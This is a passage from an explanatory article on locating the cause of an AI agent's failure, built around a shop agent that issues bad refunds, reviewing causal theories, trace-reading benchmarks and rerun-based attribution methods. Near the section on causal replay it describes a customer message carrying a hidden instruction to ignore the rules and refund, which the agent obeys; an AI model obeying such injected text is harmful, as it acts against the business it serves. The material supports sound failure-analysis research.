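Kleinberg and Mishra describe such a case. Chris gets a chickenpox vaccine on day 2, and Bob coughs on him on day 5. On day 16 Chris develops a mild form of the disease that the vaccine occasionally causes. In this example the vaccine is the real cause, and the timing fits, because the vaccine can cause chickenpox 5 to 26 days later. But it does so in only 2% of people and usually prevents the disease, so the method scores it lower than Bob's cough and identifies the cough as the cause.

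Looking for the causes of more specific outcomes might correct this. If the records listed the mild form separately from ordinary chickenpox, the vaccine could get the higher score for the mild form. Similarly, the shop could look for causes of "a bad refund that quotes an expired policy" rather than of bad refunds in general. The tool would then get a higher score when the agent quoted such a policy, even if the tool prevents more bad refunds than it causes.

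Preemption is also a problem for this method. If two people throw stones at a bottle and both throws fit the time window, the method supports both as causes, even if the bottle was already broken when the later stone arrived. Kleinberg's solution is again to describe events in more detail, for example by looking for the effects of a stone that hits an unbroken bottle. Like the extra variables in Halpern and Pearl's approach, this works only if somebody has recorded those details.

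### Following the probability through the case

Ellery Eells had a different idea, which was to follow the probability of the outcome in the individual case, from just before the suspected cause until the outcome occurs. As Kleinberg explains, he distinguished four patterns:

| What happens to the probability of the outcome | Relation between the outcome and the event |
|---|---|
| It rises to a high level at the time of the event and stays high until the outcome | The outcome happened because of the event |
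| It falls at the time of the event | The outcome happened despite the event |
| It changes to a high level at the time of the event, then falls before the outcome | The outcome happened autonomously of the event |
| It stays the same | The outcome happened independently of the event |

Suppose that in a different conversation the tool fetches an expired policy at step 3, and the chance of a bad refund rises from 2% to 80%. At step 4 the agent notices the date on the policy and decides to refuse, and the chance falls back to 2%. At step 6 the customer complains, the chance rises to 60%, and the agent issues the refund. The expired policy is the stronger cause in general, but by Eells's rule the refund happened autonomously of it and because of the complaint. This seems right, and we couldn't have learned it from the general rates or the powers of the two causes.

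The probability may change at the time of an event for unrelated reasons, so Eells held fixed other relevant factors that the event didn't cause. Kleinberg argues that this still isn't enough. Suppose a very ill patient receives a treatment that is as likely to kill her as the disease is, so her chance of survival stays the same. Doctors then discover a complete cure for the disease and give it to her, and she survives. By Eells's rule, she survived independently of the first treatment. But a probability may stay the same because two effects cancel out. Kleinberg thinks the patient survived despite the first treatment, since after the cure its side effects were the only thing that could still have killed her.

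Kleinberg and Mishra object that people rarely have enough information to work out such a trajectory. Engineers who have saved an agent's state at each step have more information, so Eells's idea may be more practical for AI failures than for the cases he had in mind.

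## Can logs alone identify the cause of a failure?

The shop could compare the retrieval tool with the generous instruction because somebody had already identified them as possible causes. An engineer who opens Tuesday's log doesn't yet know which of its searches, order records, messages and payments matter. The engineer can compare it with the logs of many other conversations and look for events that are more common in the failures. Alternatively, the engineer or a language model can read this one log and judge where things went wrong. Both approaches narrow the search, sometimes by a lot, but they have trouble telling the origin of an error from its consequences because the two usually appear in the log together.

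### Conditions that go with failure

In the early 2000s, Ben Liblit and colleagues developed statistical debugging for ordinary software. Their programs checked simple conditions as they ran, such as whether a variable was zero, and reported the results and whether they had crashed. The researchers then looked for conditions that made a crash more likely.

For the shop, one such condition is that the search returned an expired policy. Suppose the shop collects 100 conversations in which a customer wanted to return something late and the agent searched for the policy. Thirty-five of them ended in a bad refund. The search returned an expired policy in 40 of the 100, and 30 of those 40 ended in a bad refund.

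increase = P(failure | condition true) − P(failure | condition checked) = 30/40 − 35/100 = 0.40

The subtraction is needed because a program can check a condition only in runs that reach a certain point, and some of those runs are already likely to fail. If the agent looked up a customer's complaint history only after a payment error, and 90% of conversations with a payment error failed, then conversations in which it found a long history would fail 90% of the time even if the length made no difference. Subtracting the 90% failure rate for all conversations in which the agent checked the history gives an increase of zero.

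The increase of 0.40 understates the difference between conversations with and without an expired policy, because the 35% baseline includes both. Only 5 of the 60 conversations with a current policy ended in a bad refund, or 8%, so the relative risk is 9. If the shop had assigned expired policies at random, the probability of necessity (PN) would be at least 0.89. But it didn't assign them at random. Expired policies may turn up mainly for old orders, which the agent may handle badly whatever policy it reads.

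Spectrum-based fault localisation is a close relative. It ranks the parts of a program by how often failing and passing tests run them, and engineers have proposed many formulas for the ranking. Let a be the number of failing runs that contain an event, b the number of passing runs that contain it, and c the number of failing runs without it. Two common scores are:

- Ochiai = a / √[(a + c) × (a + b)]
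- Jaccard = a / (a + b + c)

For the expired policy, a is 30, b is 10 and c is 5, which gives 0.80 and 0.67.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to teams of language-model agents. Its method, FAMAS, has the agents repeat a failed task several times, then scores each action in the original attempt by how it recurs in the others. Agents rarely describe the same action in the same words, so a language model first turns every log into a list of agents, actions and results and groups the equivalent ones. The formula also adjusts for how active each agent is, because otherwise an agent that acted only once would rarely look suspicious.

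In one example, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3 the team searched the web with an inaccurate description, and a second search at step 21 was no better. Of four more attempts, two failed and two succeeded. The failed attempts tended to contain the same poor search, while the successful ones tended to contain a better one. A language model given only the original log identified a later step as the cause, where a file failed to open and the log contained the word "Error".

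Repeating the same task gives a good reference population because it removes confounding by the kind of task. FAMAS uses this approach, but it picked the labelled action in only 29% of the 184 failures that Ge and colleagues tested.

### Why consequences score higher than causes

The shop's 100 conversations can illustrate part of the difficulty. Suppose the search returned the expired policy in 40 of them, the agent quoted it to the customer in 31 of those 40, and 30 of those 31 ended in a bad refund.

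| | Search returned an expired policy | Agent quoted an expired policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 | 31 |
| Of those, bad refunds | 30 | 30 |
| Increase | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Ochiai | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.83 |

All three scores rank the quotation above the search, but the quotation may be only a symptom of the failure. The agent has usually decided on the refund by the time it quotes the policy, so the quotation predicts the refund better than the search does. If the shop only stopped the agent from quoting expired policies, the agent might keep paying the same refunds without explaining them.

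The order of events helps a little, because the quotation can't have caused the search that came before it. But if the agent had misread the order date at step 2, that mistake could have led it both to search for last year's policy and to believe that the customer was within the deadline. The expired policy would then be another symptom, and replacing it with the current one would not have stopped the refund. If the log doesn't record how the agent read the date, comparing logged events won't reveal this. Blaming the first suspicious event doesn't solve the problem either, because agents often recover from early trouble.

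### Tracing an unusual number through a causal graph

Engineers can learn more from a log if they already know what affects what in the system. In 2022, Kailash Budhathoki and colleagues published a method that uses a causal graph of these relationships to find the source of an outlier (an unusually high or low measurement).

Suppose the shop normally has 1,000 conversations a day and pays 20 bad refunds, but one Friday it pays 60. The source of the increase depends on how many customers wrote in that day. If 3,000 did, the usual 2% rate would produce about 60 bad refunds, and the shop should ask why so many people wrote. If only 1,000 did, something has happened to the agent.

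The method makes this reasoning general. It treats every measurement as a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, which covers everything else that affects it. It scores the outlier by its rarity:

outlier score = −log P(a value at least this extreme)

With natural logarithms, a result that occurs on one day in a thousand scores 6.9. The method then replaces the day's noise terms, one at a time, with values from ordinary days, and calculates how likely such an extreme result would have been. If replacing a term makes the result very unlikely, that term contributed a lot to the outlier. A term's contribution can depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the outlier score.

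This answer is about one incident rather than failures in general, but its causal information comes from the graph and the equations, which investigators must supply or learn from a period when the system was stable. The log provides only the values from the day of the incident. The method also works best for quantities such as response times and error counts, whereas most of what passes between an agent's steps is text. Nobody has a reliable equation that predicts, for example, a refund from a customer's message.

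Engineers who run large web services have adopted similar methods. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) describes one called CIRCA, which treats a failure as an unknown intervention on the graph and tries to locate it. The paper also mentions RCAEval, a collection of 735 failures from three systems for comparing 15 such methods. For AI agents, most researchers have instead asked a language model to read the log.

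### Asking a language model to find the step

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and results. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published their labelled failures as Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the decisive error in a trace, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. It contains 184 traces from 127 teams of agents. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases, but the highest accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred was only 14.2%.

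Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step, because one agent may take many steps. The benchmark has 126 traces from teams that software assembled and 58 from teams that people designed by hand. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given a whole trace at once, named the right agent in 60% of the hand-designed cases and the right step in 7%. Only the 7% figure would matter for the shop, because its agent works alone.

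One response was to train a model to diagnose failures. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained on more than 2,000 of them. Some were created by inserting faults into successful runs, and in others the decisive step was identified by testing corrections. On Who&When, the model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18%. Another response was to give an ordinary model a better procedure. Abduct-Act-Predict, a 2025 prompting method, has the model infer why a step went wrong, propose a corrected step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded.

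*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the model first record which steps used the results of earlier steps, and mark any steps that may have broken the task's requirements. The model then traces each marked step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing the decisive error. In one Who&When trace, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared on two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team gave a wrong total at step 19. The error began at step 16, because the table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place but the second agent left it out.

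*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's complaint and works backwards. Suppose an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40, uses that number in a calculation at step 12 and presents the result at step 20. The user replies that the configuration file gives 42. The model should label step 5 as the origin of the error, step 12 as its propagation and step 20 as its manifestation. To check a suspected step, SIRCA deletes it from a graph of the trace and estimates, without rerunning the agent, whether the error could still have led to the complaint. If the model has misunderstood how the steps depend on one another, the check will contain the same misunderstanding.

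Long traces are a separate problem, because models tend to settle on the first plausible error. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failures with a median trace length of 286,000 tokens, or around 200,000 words, and asked models to classify the first error that mattered. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told up to three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.48.

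When the trace was short, the same instructions lowered accuracy. GPT-5.5 found the labelled step in 51.6% of the automatically assembled Who&When cases on its first reading, but in only 43.7% after three more rounds. The typical trace there has about 2,400 tokens, so the model had probably read everything the first time. Pressing it to look again seems to have made it abandon correct answers.

### Half right, or four-fifths right?

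Methods from autumn 2026 find the labelled step in about half of the Who&When failures, up from 14% in 2025. Deng and colleagues report the highest accuracy on the whole benchmark, 52.7%, and 80.3% on a sample from its successor, *Who&When Pro*. The builders of *Who&When Pro* made its 12,326 failures by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. Accuracy is much lower on other benchmarks.

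| Benchmark | Failures tested | What the model must find | Correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Decisive step, according to experts | 17.9% for a plain reading, 52.7% for DeFA | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 | Step with the inserted error | 69.7% for a plain reading, 80.3% for DeFA | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 218 | Decisive step, according to annotators | 9.6% to 24.3% for five models | Zhu and Pu |
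| AgentRx, retail tasks | 29 | Critical step, according to annotators | 31.0% for GPT-5.5, 41.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 | Raj and colleagues |
| TELBench | 33 | Earliest harmful passage in a research agent's trace | 24.2% for GPT-5.5, 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, both with extra searching | Raj and colleagues |

These scores are not comparable. In the first two rows, the same model (GLM-5.2) read the traces in the same plain way, but its score rose from 17.9% to 69.7% because the benchmark changed. That 52-point difference is larger than the gain from any method in the table, so a claim that a system identifies the cause of 80% of failures is hard to interpret without knowing which failures it was tested on.

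Trace length explains some of this. Traces in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, so even a random guess would often be right. Decisive errors also tend to come early in Who&When, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), but often come in the middle or later in the 486 failures that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examines. Inserted errors may also stand out more than agents' own mistakes.

Accuracy also depends on what the model gets to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant because other benchmarks recorded only what the agents wrote, not the inputs and context that a developer would look at. Full traces improved accuracy by up to 76.5%. The low scores in the table may slightly understate the models' ability, since Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long inputs.

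On Who&When, Deng and colleagues also counted answers as correct if they were within three steps of the label. By that standard, the plain reading scored 68.5% and DeFA scored 71.7%. A model with no special method therefore usually gets close, but it can't reliably separate the first error from the steps around it. Nearly all of DeFA's advantage comes from identifying the exact step.

### Where the right answers come from

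All of these scores measure agreement with a label that someone chose. For Who&When, experts chose the step by reading the trace, and nobody tested their choice by correcting that step. If the experts and a language model both pick the same mistake because it is conspicuous, the model will score well whether or not that mistake caused the failure.

Inserted errors seem to avoid this problem, because the builders know where each error is. *ReCast* (2026) explains that *Who&When Pro* keeps an inserted error only if a run that had succeeded without it then fails. This is much better evidence of a but-for cause than an opinion, but it isn't conclusive for any one run, because agents behave partly at random. Suppose some inserted errors are harmless, but the agent fails from those points one time in five anyway. If the builders continue each run only once, they will keep about a fifth of these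 errors and label them decisive.

How much people agree depends on the question they are asked. In *TrajAudit*, two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in traces of coding agents. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) posed a looser question, asking three experienced engineers to read 289 traces and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. The engineers often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search before any programming, while another would accept starting with the program.

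In and colleagues conclude that language models are better than people think at finding the cause of a failure from logs, and that they score badly because benchmarks accept only one answer. They ranked the steps in each trace by how many of three engineers had marked them, and compared that ranking with one from each model. For the hand-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking. Their criticism of the benchmarks seems fair, because if two corrections would each have prevented the failure, a model that names the second has made a reasonable choice. But the engineers' votes show only which steps looked wrong to them, and a step can look wrong to all three without having affected the outcome.

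### Always blame the last step

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents change records in a database, so the researchers could check after each change whether the correct final state was still reachable. They define a decisive step as one that makes that state unreachable.

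Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a step. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In most of the others the agent simply gave up, often by passing the customer to a human, while it could still have completed the task. There the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, because it needs some label. (The definition is strict. It doesn't count a misreading that the agent could have corrected but never did, although many investigators would call that the cause.)

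This convention makes it possible to score well without reading the traces. For one agent, a rule that always picks the last step was right for 88% of the airline failures and 96% of the shop failures. On the failures that did have a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. On the three sets of traces where the rule did best, GPT-4o scored worse than the rule because it tended to look for an early root cause. On another set, where agents more often made harmful changes, the rule was right only 15% of the time and GPT-4o 32%. Mistral Small at first matched 41% of the airline labels. The researchers then told it to pick the point where the agent gave up, which clarified what the benchmark meant by "decisive" but added no information about the failures, and it matched 85%.

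Naagarajan and Streif therefore want researchers to report how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The correction is small for Who&When, but it makes the early results look worse. Always blaming the last step is right in 12% of the hand-designed cases, which is better than the 8.8% that Zhang and colleagues first reported on those cases. Always blaming the first step is right in 16% of the automatically assembled cases. Recent scores of around 50% are far above both figures, so the newer methods do extract some information from the traces.

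The share of failures with a decisive step also depends on the agent and the task. It was 87% when GPT-4.1 handled telecom customers in a newer version of the test. A company that wants to use a trace-reading model should find out which kind of failure its agent produces. If the agent mostly gives up too early, a model asked which step ruined the conversation will name one, even though there may be no such step.

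### Two origins, one log

A better reader might have found the origin in the cases so far, but Zhu and Pu built cases in which no reader could. A chain of nine components has to update a particular record, such as a customer's order. Zhu and Pu make one component choose a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing looks wrong until a later step uses it to find the record. The update then goes through without an error message, and a final check shows that the wrong record has changed.

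With the complete log, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the component's mistaken step in 97% of cases, and the weakest of the five models found it in 34%. When given only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, the models still noticed almost every failure, but none found the mistaken step more than 0.5% of the time. In 99% of all their answers, they named the step where the damage became visible.

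When the researchers removed only the record of which reference each component had chosen, every model's score for identifying the origin of the failure fell to zero. A similar log for the shop would show a search, a successful payment and a refund of the wrong order, but not which order number the agent had chosen at each step. Recording those choices would probably help more than using a better model to read the log. This has limits, because developers of proprietary models often hide the model's reasoning, and Raj and colleagues point out that the first error may occur there.

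The removal also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical logs. A model given such a log should answer that it doesn't identify the origin, and the instructions told the models to do this when the evidence was insufficient. When the shared log still contained a lot of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named an origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Any of these answers that matched the true origin did so by luck.

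Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5, 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often when the log did identify the origin, in 34% of cases instead of 24%.

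## What does rerunning the failed episode show?

Suppose the shop's software saved the agent's state before every step of Tuesday's conversation. An engineer reruns the agent 50 times from the state saved just before the search at step 3, changing nothing, and 30 of the reruns end in a bad refund. The engineer then does another 50 reruns from the same state with the retrieval tool switched off, and 10 end in a bad refund. The failure rate is therefore 60% with the tool and 20% without it.

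The reruns are a small reference population built around one incident. They all share Tuesday's order and history, so the shop no longer has to ask whether other conversations are similar enough. The engineer decides when the tool is on, so there is no confounding. The engineer can also produce as many cases as the budget allows, whereas close matches in old records soon run out. The main compromise is that Tuesday's customer can't take part again, so a language model has to play the customer. The reruns also have to use a copy of the payment system so that the 40 bad refunds don't cost real money.

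### Failures that go away on their own

A single successful rerun with the tool off shows very little, since 40% of the unchanged reruns succeed too. *MASIF* (2026) describes an experiment that restarted failed runs of agent teams at a faulty step, sometimes with the step corrected and sometimes with no change. In four of seven set-ups, correcting the step led to success in substantially more runs than restarting with no change. But in a team that solved school maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when restarted with no change, and correcting the step gave no clear additional benefit.

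*ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore scores a correction by subtracting the placebo's rate of good endings from the correction's. The placebo repeats the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue from there. If switching the tool off on Tuesday gives 80% good endings and the placebo gives 40%, the score is 40 percentage points.

Other methods change or add to the episode rather than removing anything from it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model guess which step went wrong and rewrite the plan or message there. The agents then continue from that point, three times for each edit. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step at a time with a corrected version. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair message to the recorded conversation and, if the agent then succeeds, uses that result to revise the original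 diagnosis.

| | What supports blaming a step | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | At least two of three edited runs succeed | 18% to 49% of edited runs succeeded, depending on the tasks |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | At least one of up to three corrections succeeds | 42.7% of failed runs repaired |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent succeeds after the repair message | Highest accuracy on four benchmarks among methods using the same model |

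The 49% comes from school maths problems, the same kind of task on which 42.1% of failed runs in the *MASIF* experiment recovered unaided. The two studies used different runs, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but much of the 49% may be luck. The rules in the table make this worse. If an agent succeeds in 40% of unchanged reruns, a useless edit has a 35% chance of passing the two-in-three rule, and three useless corrections have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues did run controls with a placebo message and with a repair at the wrong step.

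A failed repair is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues classified 29% to 67% of their tests as inconclusive, mostly because the agents hadn't carried out the edited instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was for a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits of the same kind solved three of the inconclusive cases.

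A correction can also help the agent in ways unrelated to the original mistake. Telling the shop's agent at almost any step to refuse the refund would prevent a bad refund. In the experiments of Bonagiri and colleagues, the model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. When the model couldn't see the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on a set of hard search questions and by 6 on medical ones. For those tasks, a language model also predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, rather than anyone running it. A successful correction therefore shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where it began.

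### Letting the agent decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids outside help by having the agent make the same decision again. In Shah's example, which is close to ours, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the payment and writes a polite confirmation. The payment did the damage, but the agent had decided to make it one step earlier.

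The software offers five interventions, after each of which the agent continues on its own:

| Intervention | What the engineer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Lets the agent choose again from the same state | The agent decides again whether to refund |
| Action | Forces a particular action | The agent asks a human |
| Observation | Replaces a tool's result | The search returns the current policy |
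| Context | Edits the history that the agent sees | The hidden instruction disappears |
| Policy | Hands the rest of the run to another model | A newer model takes over |

Resampling a step changes only the random draw, so it shows how much the outcome depended on that draw. But every later step is rerun too. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides what to do and then pays. It decides on a bad refund 30% of the time, whatever the greeting, and always carries out its decision.

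| Step that the agent repeats first | Reruns with a bad refund | Drop from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 30% | 70 points |
| Decision | 30% | 70 points |
| Payment | 100% | 0 points |

Although the greeting is irrelevant, repeating it seems to help as much as repeating the decision, because the agent then also makes the decision again. Shah therefore picks the last step at which the drop is still clearly above zero. In this case, that step is the decision, after which the agent is committed to the refund.

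The step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent changes its mind just before paying in 2% of cases. In 20 reruns from that step, the engineer will probably see no run that avoids the failure, so the rule will pick the earlier decision. In 2,000 reruns, about 40 will avoid it, so the rule will pick the payment. The rule finds the last step at which the failure could still be avoided, which may matter much less than an earlier step.

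Shah tested the method only on synthetic models, small simulated processes in which the right answer was known. In a three-step model, the method found the decisive step. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents' long conversations.

### Failures that need two errors

Now suppose a bad refund goes out only if the agent misreads the purchase date and skips a check that would have caught the mistake. On Tuesday it did both. Each time the agent repeats one of these steps, it has a 30% chance of making the same error, whether or not it makes the other one.

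| What the engineer keeps from Tuesday | Reruns with a bad refund |
|---|---|
| Both errors | 100% |
| Only the misreading | 30% |
| Only the skipped check | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

If the engineer keeps the skipped check and has the agent read the date again, the failure rate falls by 70 points. It also falls by 70 points if the engineer keeps the misreading and has the agent repeat the check step. These effects add up to 140 points, but repeating both steps lowers the rate by only 91. The order matters because the first step repeated lowers the rate by 70 points and the second by only another 21.

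The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the possible orders. Each error gets (0.70 + 0.21) / 2, or 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's second synthetic model had this structure, plus a third step that didn't matter. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for the third step.

The number of combinations doubles with every step, so a run of 20 steps has more than a million. Shah's software therefore samples some of the possible orders at random, which makes its estimates uncertain. The misreading's value of 0.455 is its share of the total effect, not the probability that it was necessary, since removing either error completely would have prevented Tuesday's refund. The two errors have equal shares because they contributed in the same way.

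### Where the chance of success falls

We can also use reruns to compare the chance of success just before and after each step. In the conversation with the greeting, the chance of avoiding a bad refund is 70% both before and after the greeting, then falls to zero after the decision. The whole loss occurs at the decision, so this comparison avoids the problem with the greeting. In a failed run, the losses at all the steps add up to the chance of success at the start, with gains counted as negative losses.

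Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for an agent that fixes bugs in real software. The agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, succeeding every time on 77 and failing every time on 28. The researchers took failed runs from 21 tasks on which it had succeeded two to six times, because the chance of success can't drop during a run if the agent never completes the task. They restarted 47 failed runs from many steps, with an average of 331 reruns for each failed run.

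The researchers then asked four language models to read the logs and name the first mistake. The measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of the 95 different steps the models named, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. A human reader did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 steps the researchers checked for that reader also showed no fall.

Some of those steps may have done a little harm. The researchers ran as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, so a real fall from 50% to 40% would look like no fall about a third of the time. Even so, starting the task afresh when the measured chance of success had dropped too low raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas starting afresh at the step a model had named reduced it slightly.

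Some failures don't begin at any particular step. *Before the Fall* describes a similar test on simple office tasks, including refunds. Of 25 failed runs, 13 had a point after which failure became much more likely, 5 were likely to fail from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. If the shop's agent is as likely to issue a bad refund when rerun from step 1 as from step 6, the engineer should look for a cause that was present from the start, such as the instruction to be generous.

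### From two failure rates to a probability

The engineer's reruns failed 60% of the time with the tool and 20% without it. The relative risk is 3, so if these rates are exact, the probability of necessity (PN) is between 0.67 and 1. The coin-toss experiment gave the same range from rates of 6% and 2%. The new range is specific to Tuesday's conversation, but it is no narrower, because the engineer still can't see how that conversation would have ended without the tool.

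Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets determines all the agent's random choices in a rerun. Sixty of the tickets lead to a bad refund with the tool on, and 20 do with it off. Tuesday's ticket was one of the 60. PN depends on how many of those 60 also lead to a bad refund with the tool off, which these two counts don't show.

| How the two sets of tickets overlap | Tickets that lead to a bad refund either way | PN |
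|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 20 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| As they would by chance | 12 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Not at all | 0 | 60/60 = 1 |

This table assumes that the agent would have drawn the same ticket on Tuesday if the tool had been off. If we assume instead that it would have drawn a new one, PN is exactly 0.80, because 80 of the 100 tickets lead to a good ending without the tool.

Dawid and Musio describe this second approach as a stochastic causal model. The investigator chooses some facts, U, that are the same in the actual and the imagined world. Everything else is random noise that operates separately in each. For Tuesday's reruns, U is the saved state before step 3, and the formula is short:

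PN = P(no failure without the tool, given U) = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

The shop cannot determine from the data whether the noise should be shared or fresh. The imagined conversation never took place, so it has no random draws to inspect, and both assumptions predict the same failure rates in every possible rerun. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to share "a matter of imagination rather than science" and say it should depend on the question being asked. The engineer makes part of this choice by picking a restore point, because everything before that point is shared.

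The fresh-noise answer can be high even when the tool makes no difference to the failure rate. If the reruns had failed 20% of the time both with and without the tool, the formula would still give 0.80, because a bad refund that had only a 20% chance of happening would probably not happen again, whatever the engineer changed. Anyone who reports 0.80 should therefore also report both failure rates, or readers may mistake chance for evidence against the tool.

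Running both versions with the same random numbers would give the engineer a definite but arbitrary answer. Once the tool is off, the model receives different text and assigns different probabilities to its next words. The same random number might then select "refund" or "refuse" depending only on the order in which the software lists the words. Sharing random numbers does make the average effect easier to estimate. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) links the draws in two branches to reduce the noise in the difference between them, while keeping the overall probabilities in each branch correct. But an average effect doesn't determine PN.

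The estimate is also subject to sampling error. With 50 reruns of each kind, the 95% interval for the relative risk is about 1.6 to 5.5, so the lower bound on PN could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.82. With 500 of each and the same failure rates, that range would narrow to 0.60 to 0.72.

### Did the reruns really start from Tuesday?

Everything so far assumes that the engineer restored the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in an environment where software tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions in place of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored each five times and compared the results with the original run.

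The five copies of each state behaved identically in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. The original run had already used some of these numbers when the researchers saved its state, but the saved file didn't record how many. Each restored copy started the same sequence from the beginning, so the copies matched one another but not the original. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

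This suggests that engineers should compare restored runs with the original, not just with each other. Checking only the final result isn't enough, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so every run reached the same result even when the steps differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change what a language model does.

If the shop only wants failure rates, it doesn't need the original sequence of tool failures, but it does need a new sequence for each rerun. If 50 reruns all used the same sequence, the engineer would wrongly count them as 50 independent tests of the tools.

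A restored state can also be wrong in ways that bias every rerun. In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the old database files back, but the program silently ignored them and kept using a version in its memory. If this happened to the shop's database, it would still list Tuesday's refund as paid. The agent might refuse to pay it again, and the engineer would think switching off the tool had worked. More reruns wouldn't help, because averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out.

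Some researchers now test for this before they interpret any results. *ReplayRCA* repeats all the recorded actions and continues only if every response is identical to the original. *RESCUE* (2026), which concerns robots, requires a restored run to reproduce the original when the random disturbances are turned off. Shen and colleagues compared every step with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps, and dropped any run that didn't match. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. These strict checks make the remaining results more reliable but exclude failures that depend on timing or chance, which may have different causes.

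### When another company runs the model

Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's computers, where exact repetition may be impossible. Engineers can usually set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, though some leading models don't allow this. At zero it should always choose the most probable word, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same request. Shah explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests the computer is processing together. A tiny difference in the result may change one word, which may then change everything the agent does afterwards.

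Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, with the same random-number seed and a temperature of 1. They could compare four pairs of answers, and none matched. When they ran a model on a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but it shows why a replay that succeeds on the shop's own computers may fail through a provider.

The shop can still compare failure rates. It should run the unchanged and changed versions through the same provider, alternating between them so that any change in the service affects both about equally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how closely restored runs match the original and to decide in advance how close a match they will accept. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier methods they reviewed, including those of Shah, of Ma and colleagues, and of Lin and colleagues.

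For Tuesday's refund, a useful report would include:

- the step from which the reruns started, and which records, tools and random streams the engineer restored
- how closely unchanged reruns matched the original conversation, and how many attempts to restore it failed
- who or what played the customer
- the exact change, and whether the person or model that wrote it knew the right answer
- the number of reruns and bad refunds, both with the change and without it
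- the range for PN, and whether any single figure assumes fresh or shared randomness

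## Can measurements inside the model show what produced one output?

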